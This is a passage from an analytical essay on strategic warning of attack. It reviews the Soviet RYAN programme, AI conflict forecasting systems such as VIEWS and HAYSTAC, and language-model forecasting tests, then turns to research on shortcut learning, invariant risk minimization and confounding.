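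Confounding would be a problem even with a complete file of reports. Andropov feared an American attack before RYAN had collected anything. That fear led to the operation, determined what its officers looked for, and could also have shaped Soviet policy directly. Alarming reports and cautious policies would then have appeared together whether or not anyone acted on the reports.

In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for RYAN with 300 posts, 50 of them filled, and monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. By then the programme had grown, yet Mikhail Gorbachev was negotiating disarmament with the United States. This rough comparison suggests that the existence of the system did not drive Soviet policy by itself. But the reports had also become calmer. The report on Able Archer in 1987 described the switch from peace to war as simulated and placed the nuclear consultations in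 the context of the exercise.

Some of the people running RYAN understood its weakness. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spoke to Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, of "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf wanted officers to keep asking whether a given development really amounted to a crisis. Neither man had records that could have answered this, since the United States never prepared the attack they were looking for. Every indicator their officers reported had some other cause, but they could not have learned from this which of the 292 indicators would have appeared before a real attack.

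## What today's automated systems have shown

Some of today's systems are easier to judge than RYAN because their makers publish predictions and later compare them with events. Their reported success depends on what the makers count as correct.

| Kind of system | What it learns from | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict forecasts | Past deaths, plus economic, political and climate data | A forecast close to the number of people later killed |
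| Satellite monitoring | Earlier images of the same place | A change that really took place |
| Detection of unusual movement | Recorded or simulated journeys | Finding the journeys that another team planted |
| Language models that sort reports | General text, sometimes with labelled reports | The category a human coder chose |
| Language models that forecast | General text | Whether deaths rose by more than a set amount |

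None of these definitions includes the cause of a build-up, so a system can score well on any of them without distinguishing an exercise from preparations for war.

### Forecasts of deaths in war

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, of how many people will die in armed conflicts that involve a state. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) lists its inputs as past violence, social and economic data, climate, geography and political institutions. Because these inputs do not include troop movements, neither a military exercise nor a build-up for war will raise the forecast.

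PRIO and Uppsala also hold contests for other forecasters. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) set out the rules of the latest one in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Entrants received about 100 variables per country and month, starting in 1990, and a similar set for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. They had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths. The correct number was zero for 87% of country-months and for 99% of the months in individual squares.

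The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score. If F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y people actually die, then

score = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number the score is simply the size of the miss.

Hegre and colleagues wanted forecasts that could draw attention to a small chance of a large war. Their example is a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. On their scoring rule, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives those odds scores 0.012 if peace holds and about 117.6 if war comes. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths scores 0 if peace holds and 120 if war comes. Averaged over many such places, the first scores 1.188 and the second 1.2, so the correct warning improves the score by 1%. An official would value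 the warning far more than that, and the difference could easily fail to show up in a year-long contest.

Simple rules have done well on this measure. Over 2018 to 2023, a rule that always predicted zero deaths in every country had an average score of 56.8. Using each country's last twelve months as its range of possible futures, a method the organisers call "conflictology", scored 49.4. Assuming that the latest available month would repeat did much worse, at 158.2, largely because of its very poor score in 2023. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the best of these benchmarks gave every country, including Ukraine, the same forecast, drawn from twenty years of global records.

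Most entries in the previous contest did worse than a rule that predicted no change. PRIO reported that in February 2025 conflictology was leading the new contest, both for countries and for smaller areas, but that ranking covered only the first months of a year-long test.

As evidence of VIEWS's record, ReliefWeb reports that the system correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Because wars tend to continue, a list copied from the year before would also have included many of them, and without that list's score nobody can tell how much the model added. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only past patterns of violence. Over 36 months, only VIEWS's best combination of models beat it, and then marginally.

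That model also shows how much the choice of measure matters. It scored 0.93 on a ranking test, meaning that it usually ranked a place and month with conflict above one without. Its average precision, which measures what share of the cases it ranks highly have conflict, was only 0.27. When nearly every case is peaceful, a system can rank well and still produce mostly false alarms.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) maps an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares there during the first half of 2023, but only 7 squares had that many. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. Such a forecast is useful for deciding where to send food or doctors, but it is little help on a border that has been quiet. Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that even sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of fighting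 in previously peaceful places.

According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, the British, German and Canadian governments use the VIEWS conflict forecasts for internal planning and to develop forecasting further. The VIEWS team rarely learns how the forecasts are used, because the subject is politically sensitive, so it cannot say whether one has changed a decision. An exception is its work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a fund that would release money before a food crisis, using conflict forecasts as part of the trigger. The fund had not started by February 2026. If it works, its payments may prevent some of the predicted suffering, and later analysis of the data will have to account for that.

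### What practitioners said in 2024

VIEWS was one of several systems that prompted the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), in Britain, to ask in 2024 whether AI could already provide strategic warning. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) reviews three years of research and draws on interviews with British and American officials who make or use models of conflict, along with academics, open-source analysts and people from industry.

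They found three types of model. The first gives each country a score for political instability, sometimes two years ahead. Policymakers may learn little from these scores, since most of them already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. The second forecasts the result of an expected event, such as an election, for which there are polls and past results. The third, which is closest to warning of attack, uses satellite images, social media and news to predict where something will happen. It usually predicts a week or less ahead and covers a small area of particular interest, such as the Taiwan Strait.

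Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, partly because data are scarce and inconsistent. They compare conflict with weather, where even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, so forecasters can learn about it from common ones. An attack can also look like an extension of an ordinary exercise, but a leader's decision turns the exercise into an attack. Their other reason was that such decisions may be impulsive or deliberately hidden, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal them.

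This finding describes the systems of late 2024, and AI has improved greatly since. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected rapid change. Better models can read more reports and may reason better about what a leader wants, which is relevant to the second reason, but they cannot add more surprise attacks to the historical record.

Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two successes. The company Rhombus Power used AI to make "reportedly accurate predictions" of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a US military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The study cites press reports for both and gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates.

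To judge the Ukrainian case, we would need to know what the system predicted during the Russian build-up of spring 2021, which did not end in an invasion. It would also help to know whether the system did better than a rule that warns whenever troop numbers pass some level. In Afghanistan, attacks were common, so a system's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always predicting an attack. If a district is attacked in six weeks out of ten, predicting an attack every week will be right 60% of the time.

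Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest testing models on Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Arab Spring, using only what analysts knew at the time. Such a test could find missed attacks but not false alarms, because the event happened in every case. Later they propose including conflicts that did not break out, which is a much better design. They write that analysts do not need to choose indicators in advance, because a model can help them see which ones matter. An earlier study of the Islamic State took a similar approach.

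### A perfect rule from three weeks

*Mining for Causal Relationships* (Stanton, Thart and colleagues, 2015) uses a dataset of 2,200 military events from June to December 2014 involving the Islamic State and its opponents. Most came from reports by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A program searched 30 weeks of data for combinations of one to three events in one week that came before a "spike" in some activity the following week. A spike was a weekly count at least one or two standard deviations above the average of the previous four weeks. The program kept a combination if it had occurred in at least three weeks and a spike had followed at least half the time.

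One of its rules linked Islamic State infantry attacks in the Iraqi city of Tikrit, in weeks when executions also spiked, to a spike in roadside bombings in Iraq and Syria the following week. The bombings spiked in every case, though such spikes normally occurred in only 19% of weeks. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the relationship "appears highly causal".

Going by the published percentages, the rule's perfect record covers only three weeks. The first four weeks have no full baseline, which leaves 26. Spikes occurred in 19% of those, or five weeks. The condition did not precede 40% of the spikes, or two of the five, so it preceded three.

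A condition that occurred in three randomly chosen weeks would come before a spike all three times only about once in 260 tries. But the search allowed for up to 1.3 million combinations. If only 10,000 of these were distinct conditions that each occurred in three weeks, about 38 of them would come before a spike every time by chance.

Stanton and colleagues tried to go beyond correlation. For each rival condition that had preceded some of the same spikes, they compared how often a spike followed when the rival occurred with the Tikrit condition and when it occurred without it. The difference averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1 across 1,180 rivals, so nearly all the rivals' apparent predictive power seemed to come from the Tikrit condition.

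With only three weeks, though, many rivals may just be other things that happened in those weeks. If a rival never occurred without the Tikrit condition, there is no second figure to subtract, and the formula as defined gives no result. A large number of rivals can then make the evidence look much stronger than three weeks of data can support.

The comparison also covers only events in the database, so it cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause. Stanton and colleagues suggest a possible one when they say that a spike in roadside bombs may reflect orders from a strategic command. The same command could have ordered the attacks in Tikrit and the executions as parts of one offensive. The rule might then predict bombings well while the offensive lasted, but stopping the executions would not prevent the bombings. Heavier reporting from Iraq in certain weeks could also have raised the recorded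 numbers of all three.

Stanton and colleagues scored the rules on the same weeks in which the program had found them. Testing the rules on the first half of 2015 would have exposed many that had fit by chance. It would have been less likely to expose a confounded rule, which would have stayed accurate if a hidden command had gone on planning in the same way. They were more cautious about another pair of rules, on armed attacks, which they thought had probably identified the causes of one offensive, at the town of Baiji.

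### Finding journeys that someone planted

Anomaly detection seems to avoid the problem of having few past attacks to learn from. The largest public effort of this kind is HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It aims to model how people normally move at any given place and time and to raise an alert when movement departs from that pattern.

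IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) says the main technical obstacle is a lack of data in which the abnormal journeys are known. HAYSTAC therefore simulates the everyday life of a population. Some teams insert activities into the simulation, and others try to find them. IARPA's programme summary, *HAYSTAC* (2025), gives the final goal as identifying 80% of anomalous activity while also producing artificial normal movement that is only 10% detectable. IARPA also scores false alarms, but the summary gives no false-alarm rate for the 80% goal.

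When anomalies are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make a detector's alerts unusable. One dataset in *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024) has 3.43 million events, of which 3,468 are planted anomalies. A detector that found 80% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would give about 2,800 correct alerts and 34,300 false ones, so about one alert in thirteen would be correct. The real proportion of journeys that matter to an intelligence service is unknown and probably much lower than the 0.1% of events that are anomalies in this dataset.

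The simulation also determines which alternative causes exist. IARPA's 2022 article mentions natural disasters, road closures and civil unrest as events that change how people move, but a simulated city contains them only if someone adds them. Without such events, the only strange things in the city are those a team planted, and the detector never has to separate a strange journey with a harmless cause from one that matters.

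Researchers outside the programme have met similar limits. *IBAD* (2026) criticises NUMOSIM, a synthetic dataset of 200,000 people in Los Angeles County, for not capturing genuine changes in behaviour. *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that verified examples are scarce because collecting them requires sensitive records of people's movements and confirmation of what happened. Two of its four tests used the same private simulation of Tokyo. A separate team planted the anomalies there and kept its rules from the people building the detector, so they could not design the detector around those rules, but the result still measures how well a detector finds the kinds of anomaly that team thought of.

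Because satellite monitoring observes real places, analysts can check whether a reported change took place. In NATO's SINBAD pilot, for example, they could look at the image again and count the vehicles. But this confirms only that the vehicles came or went, so a harmless build-up would count as a correct detection.

### A baseline that rises with the build-up

A system monitoring real places also has to keep revising its baseline, because towns grow and armies open new bases. These revisions can hide a gradual change, particularly where exercises are frequent. For example, suppose a system uses a spike rule like the one in the Islamic State study, and gives an alert when the weekly number of vehicles at a camp is more than two standard deviations above the average of the previous four weeks.

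A hypothetical camp normally holds 200 vehicles, and 600 every fourth week, when there is an exercise. The four weeks before each exercise average 300 vehicles with a standard deviation of 173, so the alert threshold, two standard deviations above the average, is 646. The exercise does not trigger an alert, as the system's designers would want.

Now suppose 30 vehicles stay behind after each exercise. The camp holds 230 in the following quiet weeks, well below the recent average. The next exercise brings the total to 630, but the threshold is now 643. After that exercise the camp holds 260, and the next one brings 660 against a threshold of 673. Both numbers rise by 30 with each exercise, so the total stays 13 below the threshold. After a year and 13 exercises, the system has given no alerts, although the camp holds 590 vehicles in an ordinary week, almost as many as at the height of the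 first exercise.

Frequent exercises hide the extra vehicles by making the range of "normal" counts very wide. If there had been no exercises and the weekly count had varied by about 10, the threshold would have been 220, and the first 30 extra vehicles would have pushed the count past it. The moving average also makes each new total part of the next baseline.

Keeping the first month's baseline would help, since the third exercise would then cross the old threshold of 646. But if an army permanently moved a brigade to the camp for harmless reasons, a fixed baseline would trigger an alert at every later exercise. Comparing quiet weeks works better, because 230 vehicles stands out immediately against 200. For that, the system needs a record of which weeks had exercises, which a vehicle count alone does not provide.

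The same could have happened to a monitor watching Ukraine's border, where much of Russia's heavy equipment stayed after the build-up of spring 2021. If the monitor had treated that summer's equipment levels as normal, it would have measured the autumn's arrivals against a higher baseline.

### Language models that sort and forecast

Before any forecast is made, language models can sort news reports into types of event for other software to count. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested this on 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. Answers counted as correct if they matched the category assigned by ACLED, a project whose staff record political violence around the world. Small general-purpose models, choosing among six categories, matched ACLED 62% to 79% of the time. Two models further trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED matched it 94% to 97%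 of the time.

The errors were systematic. Google's Gemma labelled about 18% of legitimate battles as violence against civilians, but never labelled violence against civilians as a legitimate battle. Adding phrases that cast one side as illegitimate changed up to two thirds of the general models' answers for Cameroon, but hardly any of the specially trained models' answers. If a warning system used such a model, a change in how newspapers described a conflict could look like a change in the conflict. Muki and Owolabi concluded that current models were not ready to do this work unsupervised. They tested models small enough to run cheaply, so their results are a poor guide to the most capable ones.

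Forecasting is harder to test. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o whether deaths in a country would rise above 130% of their recent level during the next 30 days. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries. Nemkova reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the model predicted.

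| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, given the country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3, given the country and dates | 0.374 |
| Simple regression on recent violence | 0.402 |

The regression used eleven measurements of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether the last fortnight had been worse than the one before, but not the identity of the country. Even so, at least two thirds of its alarms were false in every group of countries.

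The language models relied on countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language news coverage relative to the violence they suffer, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Poland and Belarus, which get heavy coverage, and so missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. A country's name is a confounded indicator in much the same way as a build-up, because it is associated with past violence but does not show whether violence will increase next month.

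Given only a name and a date, though, a model has little else to go on. Nemkova then added the recent trend in the number of violent events, and the overall scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. This suggests that the models used the numbers badly. The comparison with the regression is not quite fair, because the regression had more detailed measurements and had learned from earlier months of the same data. Both language models are also well behind today's best, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

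The definition of escalation has the same weakness as the moving baseline at the camp. If deaths rose by a quarter each period, they would almost quadruple over six periods, yet none of the increases would count as escalation. A forecaster who always predicted no escalation would have a perfect record.

Older comparisons between AI and human forecasters also need care. In preliminary results from Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025), professional forecasters still beat AI programs, but developers have since released much stronger models.

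Testing a new model on past crises is unreliable because it may have read how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids most of this problem by following the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the tested models' training data ended. The leading models often reasoned well about the two sides' incentives and material limits rather than relying on politicians' public statements. They tended to expect rapid containment at first, and later described a conflict that was becoming entrenched. However, the questions put to them started after the fighting had begun, so the study did not test whether they could tell preparations for an attack from an exercise.

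## Experiments on models and on analysts

A warning archive seldom shows which signs a model relied on, or whether it was right to rely on them. Experimenters can find out both, because they know where their data came from and can alter them. The experiments on models come mainly from medicine, image recognition and social statistics. Those on people come from psychology laboratories, surveys and a few groups of serving intelligence analysts. None of these studies involves a real attack, so applying each result to warning requires a separate argument.

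### How a network learns a shortcut

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights until it makes few errors on labelled examples. This favours any feature that separates the labels, even one that has nothing to do with what they describe. A shortcut is a feature that separates the labels in the training data for an incidental reason.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported high accuracy with such networks, but they had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset, with 408 positive images from 262 patients, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from 30,805 patients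 at a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The collection was a confounder because it determined both the label and the look of the image.

The network did well on new images from the same two collections. It lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained a network on the Spanish images and tested it on the others. They expected a smaller loss because the Spanish images all came from one region and had been published by one research team, but the loss was again large. Neither simpler models nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved the results.

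To see what the network was using, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected its answer. The maps often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The team then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million in the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

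The swaps are better evidence than the maps because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result. The same method works on any model whose inputs an experimenter can edit. It shows what affects the model's answer, but not what causes the disease.

Testing at a new hospital did not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and this ability carried over well to other hospitals. If men and women have different rates of infection, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still pass a test elsewhere. Half of the networks' performance survived the move to a new hospital, but some of that may therefore have had nothing to do with the lungs.

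A designer of warning software could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose all the training examples of attack preparation come from the Russian build-up around Ukraine, photographed in winter, and the examples of routine activity come from other places in all seasons. Snow would then distinguish the attack examples from the routine ones. A test on another winter war would not reveal the problem, and the system would raise false alarms during winter military exercises.

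Improving the data helps more than adding to it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each look for one suspected shortcut in a dataset. The detectives found that image sharpness and contrast separated the positive from the negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections made by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the shortcuts someone thought to look for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily solve it.

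### Training on several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method meant to make models ignore shortcuts. It illustrates the problem with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass, and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, but a cow's shape does not. Researchers usually shuffle data from all their sources together, which destroys this clue about which feature is the shortcut.

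Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources apart as separate *environments* and looks for features that have the same relation to the answer in all of them. Let Φ turn the raw data into features, let w turn the features into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. The ideal version is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

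Suppose Φ produces a risk score. The condition then requires a score of 7 to mean the same probability of attack on one border as on another. If it means 10% on one and 2% on the other, the best w differs between them and Φ fails the condition.

The ideal version is too hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and add a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

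The gradient measures how much rescaling the prediction for environment e alone would change the error there. It is zero when no rescaling would help. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a prediction that suits one environment better than another.

The main test used pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time. They coloured each picture red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test.

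| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training, colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 points in training and gained about 50 in the test. It performed nearly as well as the model trained without colour, although it had only two training environments and no indication that colour was the problem.

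For linear models with d features, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an invariant rule found in training will hold everywhere if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where r is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. With ten features and five dimensions, this guarantee requires at least eight environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

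*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the practical version of the method can fail. A model can behave like the invariant rule on nearly all the training data, which keeps the penalty tiny, but like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. If the new environment is far enough from the old ones, nearly all its cases fall outside the region where the model follows the invariant rule, and the model uses shortcuts just when the method was supposed to prevent it. For a warning system, the new environment would be a crisis unlike any in its records.

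### Fair comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, later tested it against its rivals. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), grew out of a complaint that researchers in the field used different data and networks, and often did not explain how they had chosen settings such as λ. Some might have chosen them by looking at the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test with seven image collections, nine training methods and three ways of choosing the settings. Each method got the same 20 random tries at its settings for each test, and they repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

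When settings were chosen using only the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen environments and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best of the nine methods reached 67.2%. In the published version of the study, which covers fourteen methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none beat ordinary training by more than one point.

The coloured digits were one of the seven collections, and the result on them depended on how λ was chosen. When the researchers chose it using the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, about as good as guessing. When they chose it using examples from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. These scores are averages over all three colourings, each used in turn as the test, so they do not match the figures in the table. They suggest that IRM can find the invariant rule if it is tuned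 on labelled examples from the new environment, which in warning would mean labelled records of the next war.

Ordinary training did well partly because it used a larger network and random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and altered colours, which already removed some shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claimed only that it was hard for the other methods to gain much on these collections, not that they could never do better.

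Whereas DomainBed tested training methods, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the choice of inputs. It used tables of data about people, for which social and medical research gives some idea of what causes what. Nastl and Hardt took 16 tasks, such as predicting income, voting, unemployment and death in hospital, and divided each dataset into domains, such as different groups of people. They then sorted the features by causal role. Of the 25 features for diabetes, they classed four as definite causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included these four and others, such as obesity and diet, that may be both cause and effect. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were effects of diabetes.

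In all 16 tasks, models using every feature predicted better than models using only the causes of the target, both in the domain they had trained on and in new ones. The all-feature models also lost less accuracy, in absolute terms, when they moved to a new domain. Adding effects of the target to the causes improved predictions in new domains. IRM and similar methods did about as well as standard models using only causal features.

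Nastl and Hardt did not think they had refuted the theory. Under the theory, a rule using the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error if the data include every direct cause and the other variables can change without limit. In data on American households, some causes were missing and the changes were modest. In simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift. Nastl and Hardt concluded that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods work.

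These experiments used the networks and methods then available, and models have changed greatly since 2020. The finding about which inputs to use depends less on model size. It set off a dispute about why causes had done so badly as inputs.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the 16 tasks where causal features had done worst. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes, including race and place of birth as predictors of income. A true cause's relation to its effect should remain stable, so either the classification was wrong or there was an unmeasured confounder. The relation hardly changed for many of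 the other features, so a model that used them gained accuracy at little risk.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal features do win. The outcome is

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a group of other features, and s is the strength of their link to the outcome. In training, s is 1. If it stays at 1, the model using all the features is better. If it flips to −1, the model that uses only x is better.

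The intermediate cases follow from the equation. Suppose x and r are independent, and let V be the variance that r contributes to the outcome in training. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the model with all the features then has an error of (1 − s)²V, and the model with only x has an error of s²V.

| Strength of the link in the new data, s | Extra error using all features | Extra error using only x |
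|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | V |
| 0.5 | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 0 (link gone) | V | 0 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 4V | V |

The model using all features performs better as long as more than half of the link remains. This may be why Nastl and Hardt needed a strong shift in their simulations before causes did better. However, r helps produce y in this equation just as x does. The simulation therefore compares a stable input with an unstable one, and provides little evidence about whether the unstable one is a cause or an effect.

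Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute models' errors under distribution shift to hidden confounders whose values differ between domains. Each American state, for instance, has its own economic policies, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with an input within every domain, but a model trained on all the domains together learns that it falls. IRM made a similar mistake. Giving the model summary statistics for each domain, such as the input's average, corrected the direction. Adding a *proxy*, a variable that depends on the hidden confounder, improved the predictions more. The model can use the proxy to estimate the confounder, even if the proxy itself has no effect on the outcome.

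They also compared five training methods on real data. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tables, averaged 69.9% in new domains with only the causes, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. IRM scored 64.9% with all features, but the comparison disadvantages it by averaging over five random choices of settings instead of using the best ones. Three of the five methods, including a neural network, did slightly better in new domains with the arguably causal features than with all features.

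When Reddy and colleagues presented the work in 2026, they again reported that IRM did much worse than a standard neural network in new domains, 65% to 81%. They advised learning what holds in each environment and adding informative variables, instead of looking for one rule that fits everywhere. They acknowledged that no finite set of proxies can fully resolve a hidden confounder.

### Which results carry over to warning

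Indicators are more like high blood pressure in the diabetes data than like smoking, because they are effects of what a forecaster wants to know. A model that used only causes would ignore troop movements and rely on factors such as grievances, alliances and the balance of forces. Many of these causes change slowly, and nobody can measure some of them, such as a leader's willingness to take risks.

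An example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to explain their method shows how much accuracy a forecaster can lose by ignoring an indicator. One variable, X₁, causes Y with some random noise, and Y causes another variable, X₂, with less noise. For warning, X₁ can stand for a government's grievance, Y for how far it has gone in preparing for war, and X₂ for visible military activity. In one of their training environments, the variance of the noise in Y is 10, so a forecaster who uses only the grievance has an average squared error of 10. A forecaster who also uses the activity, giving it ten times as much weight as the grievance, cuts the error to about 0.9.

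An invariant rule, however, would use only the grievance, because its relation to Y is the same in every environment, while the right weight for the activity depends on how noisy the environment is. If the government hid its activity completely, so that X₂ was always zero, the forecaster who used both indicators would have an average squared error of about 18, worse than a forecaster who followed the invariant rule. The better choice depends on how far an adversary can hide or fake the activity, which is the problem studied in strategic classification.

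The same trade-off appears in the earlier example of tense and calm months. A model using only the causes would give 0.1% in a calm month whatever the satellites showed. One that included the build-up would give about 4% when the satellites showed one.

Most of the results in favour of using all the features come from settings where nobody was trying to mislead the model. High blood pressure, for example, follows diabetes in much the same way from one group of patients to another. An army, however, may keep its radios quiet or stop a normal activity. Hamas's Friday protests at the Gaza fence were a sign of trouble all summer, but they were absent before the attack. This resembles the last row of the table, where the link reverses and the model relying on it does worst. The DomainBed and household results are therefore poor evidence that a warning system can safely use every feature, though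 they are good evidence that dropping everything except causes will substantially reduce accuracy when the adversary does not hide.

IRM also needs environments that contain attacks. On a border where no attack ever happened, the best rule is to predict peace whatever the signs, so a rule that was best in every environment would have to predict peace everywhere. A designer with ten borders, only one of which has seen a war, therefore cannot treat them as ten environments. The designer could treat separate wars as environments, but those wars differ in army, terrain and decade, and there are too few of them to tell a rule that holds generally from one that happened to fit.

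Hidden confounders that shift are common in military life, as when an army changes how often it holds exercises. Reddy and colleagues advise adding a proxy, which is useful here if the adversary would find it hard to fake, but the obvious proxy, a published exercise calendar, is the easiest to fake.

Measuring confounding takes more than a long record, because infinitely many combinations of hidden variables can fit the same observations. In *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024) therefore assume data from several contexts, in each of which something has changed how a few of the variables behave. One of their measures compares the distribution of variable A when someone merely observes B with its distribution when someone sets B from outside, then does the same with A and B exchanged. Without confounding, at least one of the two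 differences is zero, so the smaller one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, measures the confounding.

A defender cannot change a neighbour's exercise schedule, but outside events sometimes disrupt it. In 2020, armies cancelled or cut back exercises because of COVID-19, which was unrelated to any plan of attack. Exercises are less likely to explain build-ups in such a period, so comparing these with build-ups in ordinary years would give some evidence of how much exercises usually contribute. However, a single interruption provides limited evidence, and the pandemic also changed army movements in other ways.

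### Whether people discount an ambiguous sign

People usually adjust in the right direction when they hear of another cause, but often by too little. In the sneezing experiment described earlier, most volunteers correctly thought a cold less likely after hearing about the paw prints. Other experiments have measured the size of the adjustment.

In a classic experiment reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), the American psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 to 70. Students who believed that the writer had chosen the side rated the pro-Castro writers about 42 points more favourable to Castro than the anti-Castro ones. Other students learned that the writer had been given no choice, which was enough on its own to explain what the essay said. They still rated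 the pro-Castro writers about 21 points more favourable.

The assignment entirely explained the essay, so a reader who took full account of it should have seen little or no difference. A fluent essay might be slight evidence of sympathy, which would justify a few points but hardly 21. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie found something similar using explicit causal problems in *Do People Reason Rationally about Causally Related Events?* (2016), where participants explained away too weakly or not at all.

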